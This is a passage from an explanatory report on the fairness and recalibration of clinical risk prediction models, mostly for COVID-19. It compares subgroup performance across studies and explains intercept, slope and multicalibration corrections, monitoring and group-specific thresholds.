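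If the model had been exactly right for every group in the first period, and someone then scaled down all its risks to match the lower total in the second, the O:E would be 1.10 for White British people but 0.35 for Black Caribbean people. The model would then predict almost three times the real risk for Black Caribbean people. The O:E would be 1.17 in the most affluent fifth and 0.74 in the most deprived. A C statistic for each group cannot reveal these errors.

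The reason is probably where the virus was spreading. London accounted for 20% of the deaths in the first period and 7% in the second, and many of England's Black Caribbean and Black African residents live there. A model that includes the chance of infection therefore learns a weight for ethnicity that partly reflects where one wave spread. A hospital model such as the 4C score avoids this problem because all its patients are already ill.

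The data are also least complete in London. They cover 80% of adults in England but only 68% in London, because they leave out anyone who arrived after the 2011 census, did not take part in it or could not be matched to health records.

### The 4C score by ethnicity

Knight and colleagues checked the 4C Mortality Score by ethnic group when they first tested it, on patients who entered the study between 21 May and 29 June 2020.

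| Patients | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22,361 | 0.77 (0.76–0.77) |
| South Asian | 811 | 0.82 (0.80–0.85) |
| East Asian | 140 | 0.85 (0.79–0.91) |
| Black | 769 | 0.83 (0.80–0.86) |
| Other ethnic minority | 1,267 | 0.81 (0.79–0.84) |

The score ranked patients better in every minority group than among White patients. The same was true in the second wave, when the AUC was 0.77 for White patients and 0.82 or 0.83 for the minority groups.

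This probably reflects age more than any advantage in how the score treats minority patients, because a wider spread of ages makes it easier to rank patients by risk. At four Birmingham hospitals, White patients had a median age of 79 with an interquartile range of 19 years, while Pakistani patients had a median age of 62 with an interquartile range of 29 years.

The second-wave study also reports calibration by ethnic group, measured as the amount by which the log odds of every prediction would have to change to match the outcomes. Zero is ideal, and a negative number means over-prediction. Among Black patients, the value for deaths was −0.13, but the interval includes zero (−0.30 to 0.04). The value for the 4C Deterioration model was −0.26 (−0.38 to −0.14), which is clearer evidence of an error and means that a predicted risk of 40% corresponds to a real risk of about 34%. Knight and colleagues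 describe this as some evidence of inconsistency, and it is modest compared with the differences between countries. The model's AUC was higher for Black patients (0.79) than for White patients (0.75), so measuring ranking alone would not have revealed the over-prediction.

The 4C score did less well in Birmingham. In *COVID-19 admission risk tools should include multiethnic age structures*, Soltan, Varney and colleagues (2021) studied 2,646 patients who tested positive between February and September 2020. The score's AUC was no higher than 0.7 in any ethnic group except Indian patients, for whom it was 0.83 (0.73 to 0.93). The low AUCs are hard to attribute to ethnicity, because the score also did worse for the 1,917 White patients than it had for White patients in the national data. Some minority groups were too small for their AUCs to mean much. Only 26 patients were African, of whom 10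 died, and 16 were Chinese, of whom three died.

The same study has stronger evidence about CURB65, a pneumonia score from before the pandemic. It gives one point each for confusion, raised urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. These are the results for patients with pneumonia:

| CURB65 score | White patients | Died | Ethnic minority patients | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
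| 0–1 | 427 | 40 (9%) | 252 | 57 (23%) |
| 2 | 322 | 59 (18%) | 92 | 16 (17%) |
| 3–5 | 361 | 110 (30%) | 76 | 16 (21%) |

The death rate rose with the score among White patients but not among minority patients. A hospital that treated a score of 2 or more as a warning would have flagged 169 of the 209 White patients who died (81%, interval 75% to 86%), but 32 of the 89 minority patients who died (36%, interval 27% to 46%). This gap is too large to be explained by small numbers of patients or the choice of measure.

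This is partly because minority patients were younger, so fewer got the point for age. Missing data may also have contributed, since 21% of the minority patients with pneumonia had no CURB65 score, compared with 1% of the White patients. Soltan and colleagues blame risk factors that the scores leave out, such as obesity, air pollution and overcrowded housing, but the 4C score already counts obesity as one of a patient's other illnesses. Soltan and colleagues did not test whether adding these factors would improve the predictions.

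### Social needs at a Boston hospital

Boston Medical Center, a safety-net hospital that treats many people on low incomes, asks patients about eight kinds of social need: housing, food, medication, transport, utilities, childcare, employment and education. *Development and validation of predictive models for COVID-19 outcomes* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used the answers and medical data to predict which of 7,102 people with a positive test would be admitted, with an AUC of 0.92. Lack of food and lack of transport raised the predicted chance of admission, while housing problems added little to the prediction.

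The team then tested the model on 249 Black and 251 White patients kept out of the training data. HealthCity's *Tackling Racial Bias in Health Care Key Factor in Determining COVID-19 Outcomes* (2022) reports that the model was more likely to falsely predict admission for Black patients, and more likely to falsely predict that White patients would not need it.

Hao and colleagues measured the imbalance by dividing the false positive rate by the false negative rate (the share of admitted patients whom the model missed). The ratio was 73.6% higher for Black patients. This is an awkward measure of fairness, because two groups can have the same ratio even when the model is much worse for one of them. For example, a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% give a ratio of 0.5, as do rates of 20% and 40%.

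The ratio is also imprecise. The hospital admitted 19.5% of all the patients in the study, which would be about 49 people in each test group. If the model missed a quarter of them, the interval for that one error rate would run from 15% to 39%.

The label records the hospital's decision, so a false positive is a patient whom the model expected the hospital to admit but whom it did not admit. If Black patients had more false positives and White patients had more false negatives, the model may have overestimated how ill Black patients were, or doctors may have admitted White patients more readily than equally ill Black patients. Hao and colleagues suggest that unmeasured factors or missing values are responsible, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The label reflects more than illness, since the predicted chance of admission fell as the hospital filled up.

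The team did not test the model separately on Hispanic patients, partly because 44% of all patients had no recorded race, and about 80% of the patients without a recorded race identified as Hispanic or Latino. The team also did not report error rates by whether patients had enough food or had transport. The study therefore shows that social needs help to predict admission, but not whether the predictions are as good for people with those needs as for people without them.

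### Four outcomes, tested twice

A second Boston project, by Estiri and co-workers, looked for differences across a wider range of outcomes. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Evaluating Bias in Medical AI* (2022) summarises the work. The team trained models on health records from the first months of the pandemic to predict whether an infection would lead to hospital admission, intensive care, ventilation or death. The models used only information from before the infection, which excluded oxygen readings and blood tests from the illness itself.

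The team tested the models on past records and on patients who fell ill later, comparing discrimination, accuracy and calibration across groups. The differences followed no consistent pattern. A model could do worse for a group on one task while doing better for another group. Chance would produce such results in many small comparisons, but the models could also have had real faults that varied with the outcome and the period.

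A more consistent difference was that nearly all the models had slightly higher error rates for older patients when the team measured errors for individual patients rather than whole groups.

Some of that is unavoidable if the error is the gap between a patient's predicted risk and what happened, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. Among patients with a true risk of 2%, a perfect model predicts 2%. It is wrong by 0.02 for the 98% who survive and by 0.98 for the 2% who die, an average of about 0.04. Among patients with a true risk of 20%, a perfect model's average error is 0.32. Outcomes are less certain for older patients, so a fair test would compare each age group's error with a perfect model's error at the same level of risk.

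### Differences that appear only in combination

Most subgroup reports look at one trait at a time, which can hide a fault completely. Suppose 50 people die in each of four groups, and a model flags 30 of the poor women, 50 of the richer women, 50 of the poor men and 30 of the richer men. Sensitivity is then 80% for women, men, poor patients and richer patients alike, yet the model misses 40% of the deaths among poor women and none among poor men.

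Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, looked for such patterns in a model that predicts death in intensive care. Theirs is not a COVID-19 study. It uses MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive care patients from one Boston hospital, with 4,400 stays and 494 deaths in the test data. Five ethnic categories, two sexes and three types of insurance make 30 combinations. These are the results for Black patients, with intervals calculated from the counts:

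| Group | Patients | Deaths | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black patients | 472 | 41 | 80% (66–90%) |
| Black women with Medicare | 113 | 18 | 94% (74–99%) |
| Black women with "other" insurance | 106 | 5 | 40% (12–77%) |

The overall figure does not show the gap between 94% and 40%. But the 40% is based on only five deaths, of which the model predicted two. Had it predicted two more, the sensitivity would have been 80%. Thirty combinations can be paired in 435 ways, so some large gaps will arise by chance. Al Noman and colleagues call the estimate imprecise.

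The results for false positives are more convincing than those for sensitivity, because far more patients survived than died. The model flagged 20.6% of survivors among all White patients. Across four combinations of sex and insurance, each with 543 to 817 White patients, this figure ranged from 15.3% to 23.0%, a wider spread than chance would normally produce. Sensitivity in the same four groups ranged from 68% to 78%, a spread that could easily be due to chance.

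The false positives are less clear evidence of unfair treatment. Medicare, the US public insurance programme, mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so a comparison by insurance is partly a comparison by age. Any model will also produce more false positives among survivors who were more seriously ill. Separating these effects would require splitting the patients by age and severity too, but the median combination already had only five deaths.

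Since reporting every possible combination won't solve this, a hospital can choose a few in advance where it has a specific reason to expect the model to perform poorly, such as older patients from poor areas if the hospital has been short of beds. It can then pool data with other hospitals until each combination includes enough deaths to judge. For the rest, it can publish the counts and say that there are too few data to judge.

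### Which differences recur

Models rank patients by risk less accurately within age bands than across all ages in nearly every study that reports this, including both Qcovid tests and the Massachusetts models. The age band with the worst ranking varies between studies. Qcovid's C statistic was lowest at 90 and over, while the Massachusetts models did worst in patients under 50, though that result is based on very few deaths.

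Models rank patients by risk about equally well among men and among women. The AUC of the 4C score was 0.77 for men and 0.76 for women. Sensitivity differs more, but which sex has the higher sensitivity depends on how researchers set the cut-off. Nafilyan and colleagues flagged the 5% of each sex with the highest predicted risks, which meant a lower cut-off for women, and caught 72% of the women who died and 66% of the men. The Massachusetts team used one cut-off for everybody and caught a smaller share of severe cases among women than among men.

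No ethnic group consistently gets worse predictions. *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) raised concerns that an intensive care model trained on an older version of the MIMIC data might be unfair to Black and publicly insured patients. In the COVID-19 studies, the 4C score ranked risk more accurately among minority patients than among White patients in two waves, and CURB65 badly underestimated the risk to minority patients in Birmingham.

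The 4C Deterioration model and the Boston admission model both overestimated risk for Black patients. Both outcomes depend partly on doctors' decisions, about admission in Boston and about intensive care and ventilation in the 4C data. The evidence of overestimation was weak for death alone. Two studies are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to check calibration by ethnic group whenever the predicted outcome includes a decision about care.

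There is too little evidence to say whether any difference in performance by poverty recurs across studies. Of these COVID-19 studies, only the two QCovid studies report performance by deprivation, and they cover the general population, not hospital patients. The Birmingham researchers linked deprivation to intensive care admission but tested the scores only by ethnicity. Hospitals in England could provide much of the missing evidence by using the postcodes they already hold to test performance by deprivation.

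## What can recalibration repair?

When a model's predicted risks are too high or too low, a hospital can often correct them without building a new model. The simplest form of recalibration raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk, and a stronger form also changes how far apart the predictions are. A hospital can go further and re-estimate the model's weights from new patients' data. Recalibration needs little data and works well against errors that all patients share, but an error that affects only one group needs a correction for that group.

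### From a new intercept to new weights

Recalibration works with log odds, the scale on which a logistic regression adds up its weights. The logit of a risk p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and the corrected risk is

$$\text{logit}(\text{new risk}) = a + b \times \text{logit}(\text{old risk})$$

The intercept a moves all risks up or down, and the slope b sets how widely they spread. With a = 0 and b = 1, the risks stay the same.

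To correct only the intercept, a hospital fixes b at 1, takes recent patients whose outcomes it knows, and chooses the a that makes the predicted number of deaths equal the actual number. Setting a to −0.50 multiplies everyone's predicted odds of death by 0.61, so a predicted risk of 20% becomes about 13% and one of 50% becomes about 38%.

Changing the slope as well as the intercept can correct predicted risks that are too extreme. With an intercept of a = −0.4 and a slope of b = 0.8, a predicted 5% becomes 6%, 20% becomes 18% and 80% becomes 67%. A new intercept alone could not do this, because it moves all risks in the same direction. De Jong and colleagues thought most of the models they tested needed both corrections.

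Refitting goes further and gives each predictor a new weight. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer blood tests, recommends re-estimating some or all weights when the links between predictors and outcome differ substantially in the new population. But if the model still ranks patients well, simple recalibration often improves calibration about as much as refitting, according to the review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*.

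Refitting can even do harm when there are few new outcomes. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, studied a score that uses 14 survey answers to estimate whether a US school student had attempted suicide in the past year. They built the score on the 2015 survey and applied it to four later surveys. Its AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but it overestimated the average risk in three of them.

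The team then updated the score with samples of different sizes. With 250 students, about 25 of whom would have reported an attempt, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04, and correcting only the intercept gave better results in all 50 repetitions. The intercept correction also needed data, bringing calibration close to ideal in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 students and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. About 10% of students reported an attempt, similar to the death rate among hospital patients in the second COVID-19 wave, so a hospital may need samples of roughly this size.

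### A New York model and a Dutch model

Van Klaveren and colleagues tested how well two models, NOCOS from New York and COPE from the Netherlands, performed on later patients and in a different place. Both models were trained on data from patients who arrived between March and August 2020, and the team tested each on patients from both places who arrived between September and December.

The death rate, which includes patients who went to a hospice, fell from 21.0% of 12,163 patients to 10.1% of 2,137 in New York. In the Netherlands it barely changed, from 10.8% of 5,831 patients to 10.0% of 3,252. These are the results for predicting death within 28 days in the second wave:

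| Model | Tested in | AUC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Average error of predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE (Dutch) | Netherlands | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.08) | 0.98 (0.86–1.10) | 0.8 points |
| COPE (Dutch) | New York | 0.78 (0.75–0.81) | −0.33 (−0.50 to −0.17) | 0.82 (0.66–0.97) | 2.9 points |
| NOCOS (New York) | New York | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | −0.50 (−0.65 to −0.34) | 1.33 (1.10–1.57) | 5.1 points |
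| NOCOS (New York) | Netherlands | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) | −0.39 (−0.51 to −0.28) | 1.55 (1.36–1.74) | 4.0 points |

The calibration intercept is the value of a that a model needs when b is fixed at 1. NOCOS, New York's own model, predicted that about 15% of the city's second-wave patients would die, but 10% did. The Dutch model was better calibrated in New York than NOCOS was. Both models ranked patients by risk more accurately in the Netherlands than in New York, so the lower AUCs in New York probably have more to do with the patients or their records than with either model.

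COPE performed well in the Netherlands partly because the team had corrected it in advance. A version based only on Dutch patients from March 2020 predicted an average second-wave mortality of 17.1%, and a version based on the whole first wave predicted 12.3%. The final model also included the date of admission, which the team set to the end of the first wave. This cut the over-prediction to 0.5 percentage points. In New York, the same step reduced the over-prediction only from 7.2 to 5.2 points. Van Klaveren and colleagues suggest that the effect of the first wave lasted longer there.

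To judge whether recalibration would improve decisions, the team calculated net benefit. It counts the flagged patients who die and subtracts a penalty for the flagged patients who survive:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{flagged and died}}{n} - \frac{\text{flagged and survived}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk at which doctors act. With t at 20%, a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correctly flagged death. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die, and a model that over-predicts flags 250 patients, 70 of whom die. Its net benefit is 0.070 − 0.180 × 0.25 = 0.025. If the recalibrated model flags 150 patients, 60 of whom die, the net benefit rises to 0.0375. Recalibration leaves ten more deaths unflagged but avoids 90 false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a model with a negative net benefit is worse than no model.

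Recalibrating the intercept and slope to second-wave patients clearly improved the net benefit of the mortality predictions in New York. Before recalibration, the Dutch model had a negative net benefit at thresholds above 35%, and afterwards the two models were about equally useful. The team estimated the intercept and slope on the same patients it used to measure the benefit, which exaggerates the improvement, though probably not by much because there were 216 deaths and only those two numbers to estimate.

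Recalibration helped little in the Netherlands. COPE hardly needed it, and although NOCOS did, it over-predicted mainly for low-risk patients. Lowering a risk from 8% to 4% does not change the decision of a doctor who acts at 20%. Recalibration also makes no difference in a hospital that always gives extra attention to the tenth of patients with the highest risks, because it does not change which patients those are.

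The predictions of intensive care were harder to repair. The models predicted mechanical ventilation in New York and intensive care admission in the Netherlands, where the test left out patients over 70 because of the hospitals' triage policy.

| Model | Tested in | AUC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE | Netherlands | 0.83 (0.78–0.89) | −0.50 (−0.81 to −0.19) | 1.56 (1.11–2.01) |
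| NOCOS | Netherlands | 0.80 (0.74–0.87) | 0.15 (−0.16 to 0.45) | 1.52 (1.05–2.00) |
| COPE | New York | 0.74 (0.71–0.77) | −0.86 (−1.00 to −0.71) | 1.13 (0.90–1.37) |
| NOCOS | New York | 0.69 (0.65–0.74) | −0.09 (−0.24 to 0.07) | 1.18 (0.85–1.50) |

In New York, recalibration clearly improved COPE. Its predictions had been far too high, possibly because it was designed to predict admission to intensive care rather than ventilation. NOCOS was already well calibrated. In the Netherlands, recalibration lowered the net benefit of both models at thresholds below about 30%. Above that level, both models had a negative net benefit even before recalibration.

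Van Klaveren and colleagues think that changing the intercept and slope was not flexible enough. The a and b that fit best across all patients can give worse results near the threshold where doctors act. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* cites a finding that this kind of recalibration may be adequate at the threshold when the errors there resemble those in most of the data. In the malnutrition study, which examined a model in use at a large New York health system, correcting both intercept and slope generally worked better than correcting the intercept alone, including within subgroups. The Dutch intensive care test was also small, with 45 admissions among 706 patients.

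### Undoing a change to the training data

Researchers can sometimes calculate the correction without new patients, because they caused the error themselves. Bhatia and colleagues had complete records for 170 patients in Delhi who died and 430 who survived. Boosted trees tend to favour the larger group, so the team undersampled the survivors, randomly removing them until 205 were left. This raised the death rate in the data from 28% to 45%, so a model trained on these data will predict risks that are too high for the original 600 patients.

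The odds of death in the reduced data are 430/205, or 2.1, times too high. Multiplying each predicted odds by 205/430 reverses this, and is the same as recalibrating with b = 1 and

$$a = \log\frac{205}{430} \approx -0.74$$

The correction lowers a predicted risk of 80% to 66% and one of 50% to about 32%, so a cut-off of 50% on the uncorrected scale is equivalent to a corrected cut-off of about 32%. Bhatia and colleagues report no such correction. It would not change how their model ranks patients, but without it, a doctor who reads the output as a probability would overestimate the danger.

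The corrected figure is still an average, because the team kept equal numbers of mild, moderate and severe survivors, about 68 of each. That is 27% of the 250 mild cases but 84% of the 81 severe ones. An uncorrected prediction of 50% should therefore fall to about 21% for a patient who resembles only the mild survivors, and to about 46% for one who resembles only the severe survivors. The team could have avoided the problem by weighting each remaining survivor in training, for example by 3.7 for each mild case.

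### When the errors of two groups cancel out

A correction based on all patients can miss errors in individual groups:

| | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Group B | 50 | 70 | 1.40 |
| Both groups | 150 | 150 | 1.00 |

The predicted and observed totals already match, so correcting the overall intercept changes nothing. A new slope could help if group A's patients mostly have higher predicted risks than group B's, but patients with the same original prediction would still get the same recalibrated risk, whichever group they belong to.

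Using a separate intercept for each group can correct miscalibration that differs between groups. If each group has 500 patients and everyone in a group has the same predicted risk, group A needs an a of −0.27 and group B an a of 0.38. These corrections would change a predicted risk of 15% to 12% for a patient in group A and to 21% for a patient in group B. Knight and colleagues' figure of −0.26 for Black patients, from their test of the 4C Deterioration model, is this kind of correction for one group.

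Models that are well calibrated overall are often poorly calibrated for particular groups. In *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population*, every model was less well calibrated within regions of England than overall. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) examined two widely used models, one for cardiovascular disease and one for bone fractures, in more than a million patients each. Both were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socio-economic status and immigration history. Subgroup recalibration reduced the variance between groups in how far their average predictions were off by 98.8% for the cardiovascular model and 94.3% for the fracture model.

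### Multicalibration

Recalibrating a model separately for each group is simple when every patient belongs to exactly one group, but a 75-year-old woman from a poor area belongs to at least three. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) points out that separate recalibration fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list.

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration, which requires a model's predicted risks to match actual outcome rates, within a chosen tolerance, for every group on a list and at every level of predicted risk. If the list held only a few large groups, a model could pass by giving everyone in a group the group's average risk, which would hide the members in most danger. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore want the list to include many smaller, overlapping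 groups. If the members in most danger form one of these groups, the model has to get their risk right too.

The algorithm corrects an existing model in four steps:

1. List the groups, which may overlap, and sort the predictions into bands such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. In each band of each group, compare the average prediction with the share of patients who had the outcome.
3. Where the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift the predictions of those patients by the size of the gap.
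4. Repeat until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

The corrections must be repeated because correcting one group can disturb another. The table shows this for 800 invented patients, using a simpler version based only on group averages, without the bands. The poorest areas have 300 patients aged 70 and over and 100 younger ones, and the other areas have the reverse. The tolerance is 1 percentage point.

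| Group | Actual death rate | Original prediction | After correcting by age | After correcting by area | After correcting by age again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and over | 24.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Under 70 | 7.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| Poorest areas | 22.3% | 16.3% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 21.6% |
| Other areas | 8.8% | 8.8% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.4% |

The prediction for the other areas was right at first, but correcting by age made it inaccurate. Correcting by area then made the predictions for the age groups slightly inaccurate. After the third correction, every gap was under 1 point, and the algorithm stopped.

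The correction process always stops if the measured rates are accurate. Shifting the predictions for a share w of the patients by a gap d lowers the model's average squared error by w × d², and that error can't fall below zero. Because each shift lowers the error, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues could prove that multicalibration need not make a model less accurate overall.

Correcting a model for one trait at a time does not guarantee accurate risk estimates for patients who belong to two groups, such as older patients from the poorest areas. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) compared correcting by single traits with correcting by combinations of traits in models that predicted hospital admission at two Boston emergency departments. The researchers measured the average calibration error across combinations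 of race, ethnicity and gender.

| Hospital | No correction | Correction by single traits | Correction by combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess (160,016 visits) | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Boston Children's (22,222 visits) | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

Correcting by combinations worked better at both hospitals, and the AUC stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected models. But much of the error remained. To avoid fitting chance patterns, the algorithm also skipped any group with less than 0.1% of the patients, or about 22 visits at Boston Children's. American Indian or Alaska Native children made only 28 visits there, so dividing them by gender leaves at least one group without a correction.

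A multicalibrated model can also have a higher percentage error for groups in which the outcome is rarer, as La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023) note in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, a prediction of 21% is acceptable for a group with a 20% death rate, and so is a prediction of 2% for a group with a 1% death rate, even though the second prediction is twice the actual rate.

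### A COVID-19 model without COVID-19 patients

In March 2020, the Israeli health organisation Clalit wanted to know which of its members would be in most danger if they caught the virus, but Israel had not yet had a COVID-19 death. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (Barda, Riesel and colleagues, 2020) describes an unusual use of subgroup recalibration to build a model anyway.

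They first trained boosted trees to predict who would go to hospital with a severe respiratory infection or sepsis within a year. The data covered 1,050,000 members, of whom 11,718 had this outcome, and the AUC was 0.82. They assumed that people prone to these illnesses would also be prone to severe COVID-19.

Next, they took the death rates by age and sex that the Chinese Center for Disease Control published. These gave one rate for each age band and one for each sex, so the team adjusted them for the make-up of Israel's population. The algorithm then shifted the predictions for each age and sex group until every group's average was within 1% of its target. The largest corrections raised the predicted risks for older people.

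By July 2020 the team could check the result on 4,179 members who had tested positive by mid-April, 143 of whom had died. The AUC was 0.943 (0.926 to 0.956), and the predicted risks were much closer to the actual death rates than before the correction. The table compares two cut-offs with the criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which classed people as high-risk if they were 65 or over or had one of several illnesses.

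| Rule | Patients flagged | Deaths flagged | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of at least 10% | 8% | 71% (64–79%) | 30% |
| Predicted risk of at least 5% | 15% | 88% (83–93%) | 20% |
| CDC criteria | 40% | 98% (95–100%) | 8% |

Clalit phoned members with a predicted risk of at least 10% and sent text messages to those with at least 5%. It also used the predictions to help decide who got tested first and which confirmed patients could stay out of hospital.

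Much of the high AUC comes from age, since the patients who died were 80 years old on average and the survivors 43. The study also provides little evidence about calibration among younger people, because only five of the 3,091 patients under 60 died. Under 40, the death rate was 0.2%, so if the tolerance meant one percentage point, the algorithm would have accepted an average prediction of 1.2%, six times the actual rate.

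Barda and colleagues had also planned to calibrate the model for people with particular illnesses, but they doubted the quality of the published Chinese figures. They had no calibration targets for poverty or ethnicity and did not test the model's performance by either. They consider the lack of individual data the most serious limitation, because a hospital cannot test such a model before using it and could start using a bad one at the worst moment.

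### What recalibration leaves unrepaired

Clalit could use death rates from another country, but most hospitals that recalibrate a model need data on deaths among their own patients, and early in an outbreak there are few. Suppose 20 of a hospital's first 200 patients have died, and the best estimate of a is −0.50. Even if all the patients had the same predicted risk, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.96 to −0.04. A predicted risk of 20% could then correspond to a real risk of 9% to 19%. If the hospital recalibrates separately for several groups, each group will have even fewer deaths, and the errors due to chance may well be larger than the errors the hospital is trying to correct.

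Multicalibration needs even more data. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, the number of patients with known outcomes needed grows with the cube of the required precision, so halving the permitted error requires about eight times as many patients. Setting patients aside for a separate correction also leaves fewer for training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark tests in which ordinary calibration methods produced better multicalibrated models than splitting the data this way.

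Recalibrating all patients with the same intercept a and positive slope b doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same. Recalibrating each group separately can change the order of patients from different groups, but it doesn't supply missing information about individuals. For example, if oximeters read too high for some patients with darker skin, a group correction can raise the group's average predicted risk to the right level. But it can't identify which patients had misleading readings, so it will overestimate the risk of some and still underestimate that of others.

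Finally, recalibration reproduces any distortion in the label. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 patients aged 60 and 40 of 100 aged 80 needed intensive care, but the hospital admitted 18 and 8. Recalibrating by age would move the average predictions to 18% and 8%, and checks against the hospital's records would not reveal the error. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that nobody can detect this kind of error in the observed data without knowing how the bias arose. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues aim to address only bias that arises when a model learns from data, not bias already in the data.

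The Boston emergency data may contain such a distortion. At Beth Israel Deaconess, 39% of visits by White patients ended in admission, compared with 14% of visits by Black patients. Differences in age and illness could explain much of the gap. But if doctors also admitted Black patients less often than equally ill White patients, multicalibrated predictions would reproduce that disparity.

### Updating a model again and again

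A correction can go out of date as treatments and patients change, so researchers have recently studied when to repeat it. Subgroup corrections may last longer than expected. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) corrected models' average predictions for groups defined by age, gender, socio-economic status and similar traits, then tested the models on different populations. The correction still reduced the average error of the groups' predictions by 72% in two experiments, one with a change of place and time and one simulating migration.

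A hospital can monitor calibration with the test described in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), which needs only four running totals for each band of predicted risk: the number of patients, the actual deaths, the predicted deaths and the expected random variation. In simulations, the test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, and after 2,000 patients it detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs. Restarting the totals every month or quarter prevents a long period of good calibration from hiding a recent change. A hospital could keep the same totals for each social group, but a small group might take years to reach 2,000 patients.

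*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor that does not have to wait for deaths to occur and be recorded. The model it monitored predicted death within two weeks on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor compared the model's recent outputs with earlier ones, and a large enough change triggered retraining on recent patients. Between March 2019 and August 2020, this worked better than leaving the model alone or retraining it at fixed intervals, though the published gain is implausibly large. The best version used the latest 60 days of data.

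If a new drug halves the death rate but patients arrive just as ill as before, the model's outputs stay the same and such a monitor detects no change. The hospital would therefore still need to count deaths.

Frequent retraining may not be necessary. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study by Davis and co-workers of a model for kidney injury after a heart procedure. Based on monitoring, they retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice in six years. This gave better calibration than leaving it unchanged or retraining it every year.

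Each update can also make a model worse. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested updates that had improved a model's score on validation data and found that 12.5% to 25.6% of them, depending on the collection of datasets, were false improvements, meaning they had no benefit or did harm on new data. False improvements made up 38% to 64% of the updates that seemed to add half a percentage point or less, compared with at most 4% of those that seemed to add more than two points.

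Sunaryono proposes choosing an update on one part of the data, testing it on another, and accepting it only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements among accepted updates to between 0% and 1.7%. Such a strict rule presumably also rejects some updates that would have helped.

Recalibration can also do harm when doctors act on the predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns that frequent updates can introduce new biases, and that hospitals have little guidance on how to update. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of death, and doctors respond with closer monitoring, so that only 20 die. Recalibration then lowers the predicted risk for similar patients to 20%. If doctors stop monitoring them closely because of the lower figure, 40 of the next 100 will die. To avoid this, the hospital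 has to record the care patients received after the prediction and account for it in the update.

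## Should groups get different thresholds or different models?

Recalibration corrects predicted risks, but a hospital must still choose the risk threshold at which its doctors act. With a single threshold, even an accurate model can flag a larger share of the patients who die in one group than in another. Some researchers therefore give each group its own threshold, and others change how the model is trained. Both approaches are rare. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviewed 22 prominent articles on COVID-19 models. Only 9% used separate models for men and women, and none evaluated fairness metrics, which compare a model's performance between groups.

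### Separate thresholds in New York

In *Identifying and mitigating bias in algorithms used to manage patients*, Li, Yoon and colleagues (2021) trained logistic regressions to predict hospital admission, ventilation and death, using the records of about 21,800 people who tested positive in 2020 at four New York City hospitals. They called a model biased if its sensitivity differed significantly between men and women, between White and other patients, or between people above and below the age of 62. The table shows how many of 100 runs, each on a random split of the data, produced a biased model.

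| Predicted outcome | By sex | By race | By age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Ventilation | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Admission | 100 | 4 | 100 |

Bias by age and sex was far more common than bias by race, but nearly all the bias by sex was in predictions of admission. Sample size probably explains part of this pattern. The hospitals admitted 8,851 of these people and 1,407 died, so a gap of the same size is easier to detect in predictions of admission than in predictions of death. Combining all non-White patients into one group could also hide differences among them.

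Li and colleagues then adjusted each group's threshold to equalize sensitivity. They call this calibration, but it does not change the predicted risks. The average gap in sensitivity fell from 0.063 to 0.016. The AUC stayed at 0.943 because it does not depend on the threshold.

Average sensitivity rose from 0.527 to 0.955 because the team also required a sensitivity of at least 85%, which lowered the thresholds for almost everyone. Making the groups more equal could by itself have left the average unchanged, by catching more deaths among women and fewer among men.

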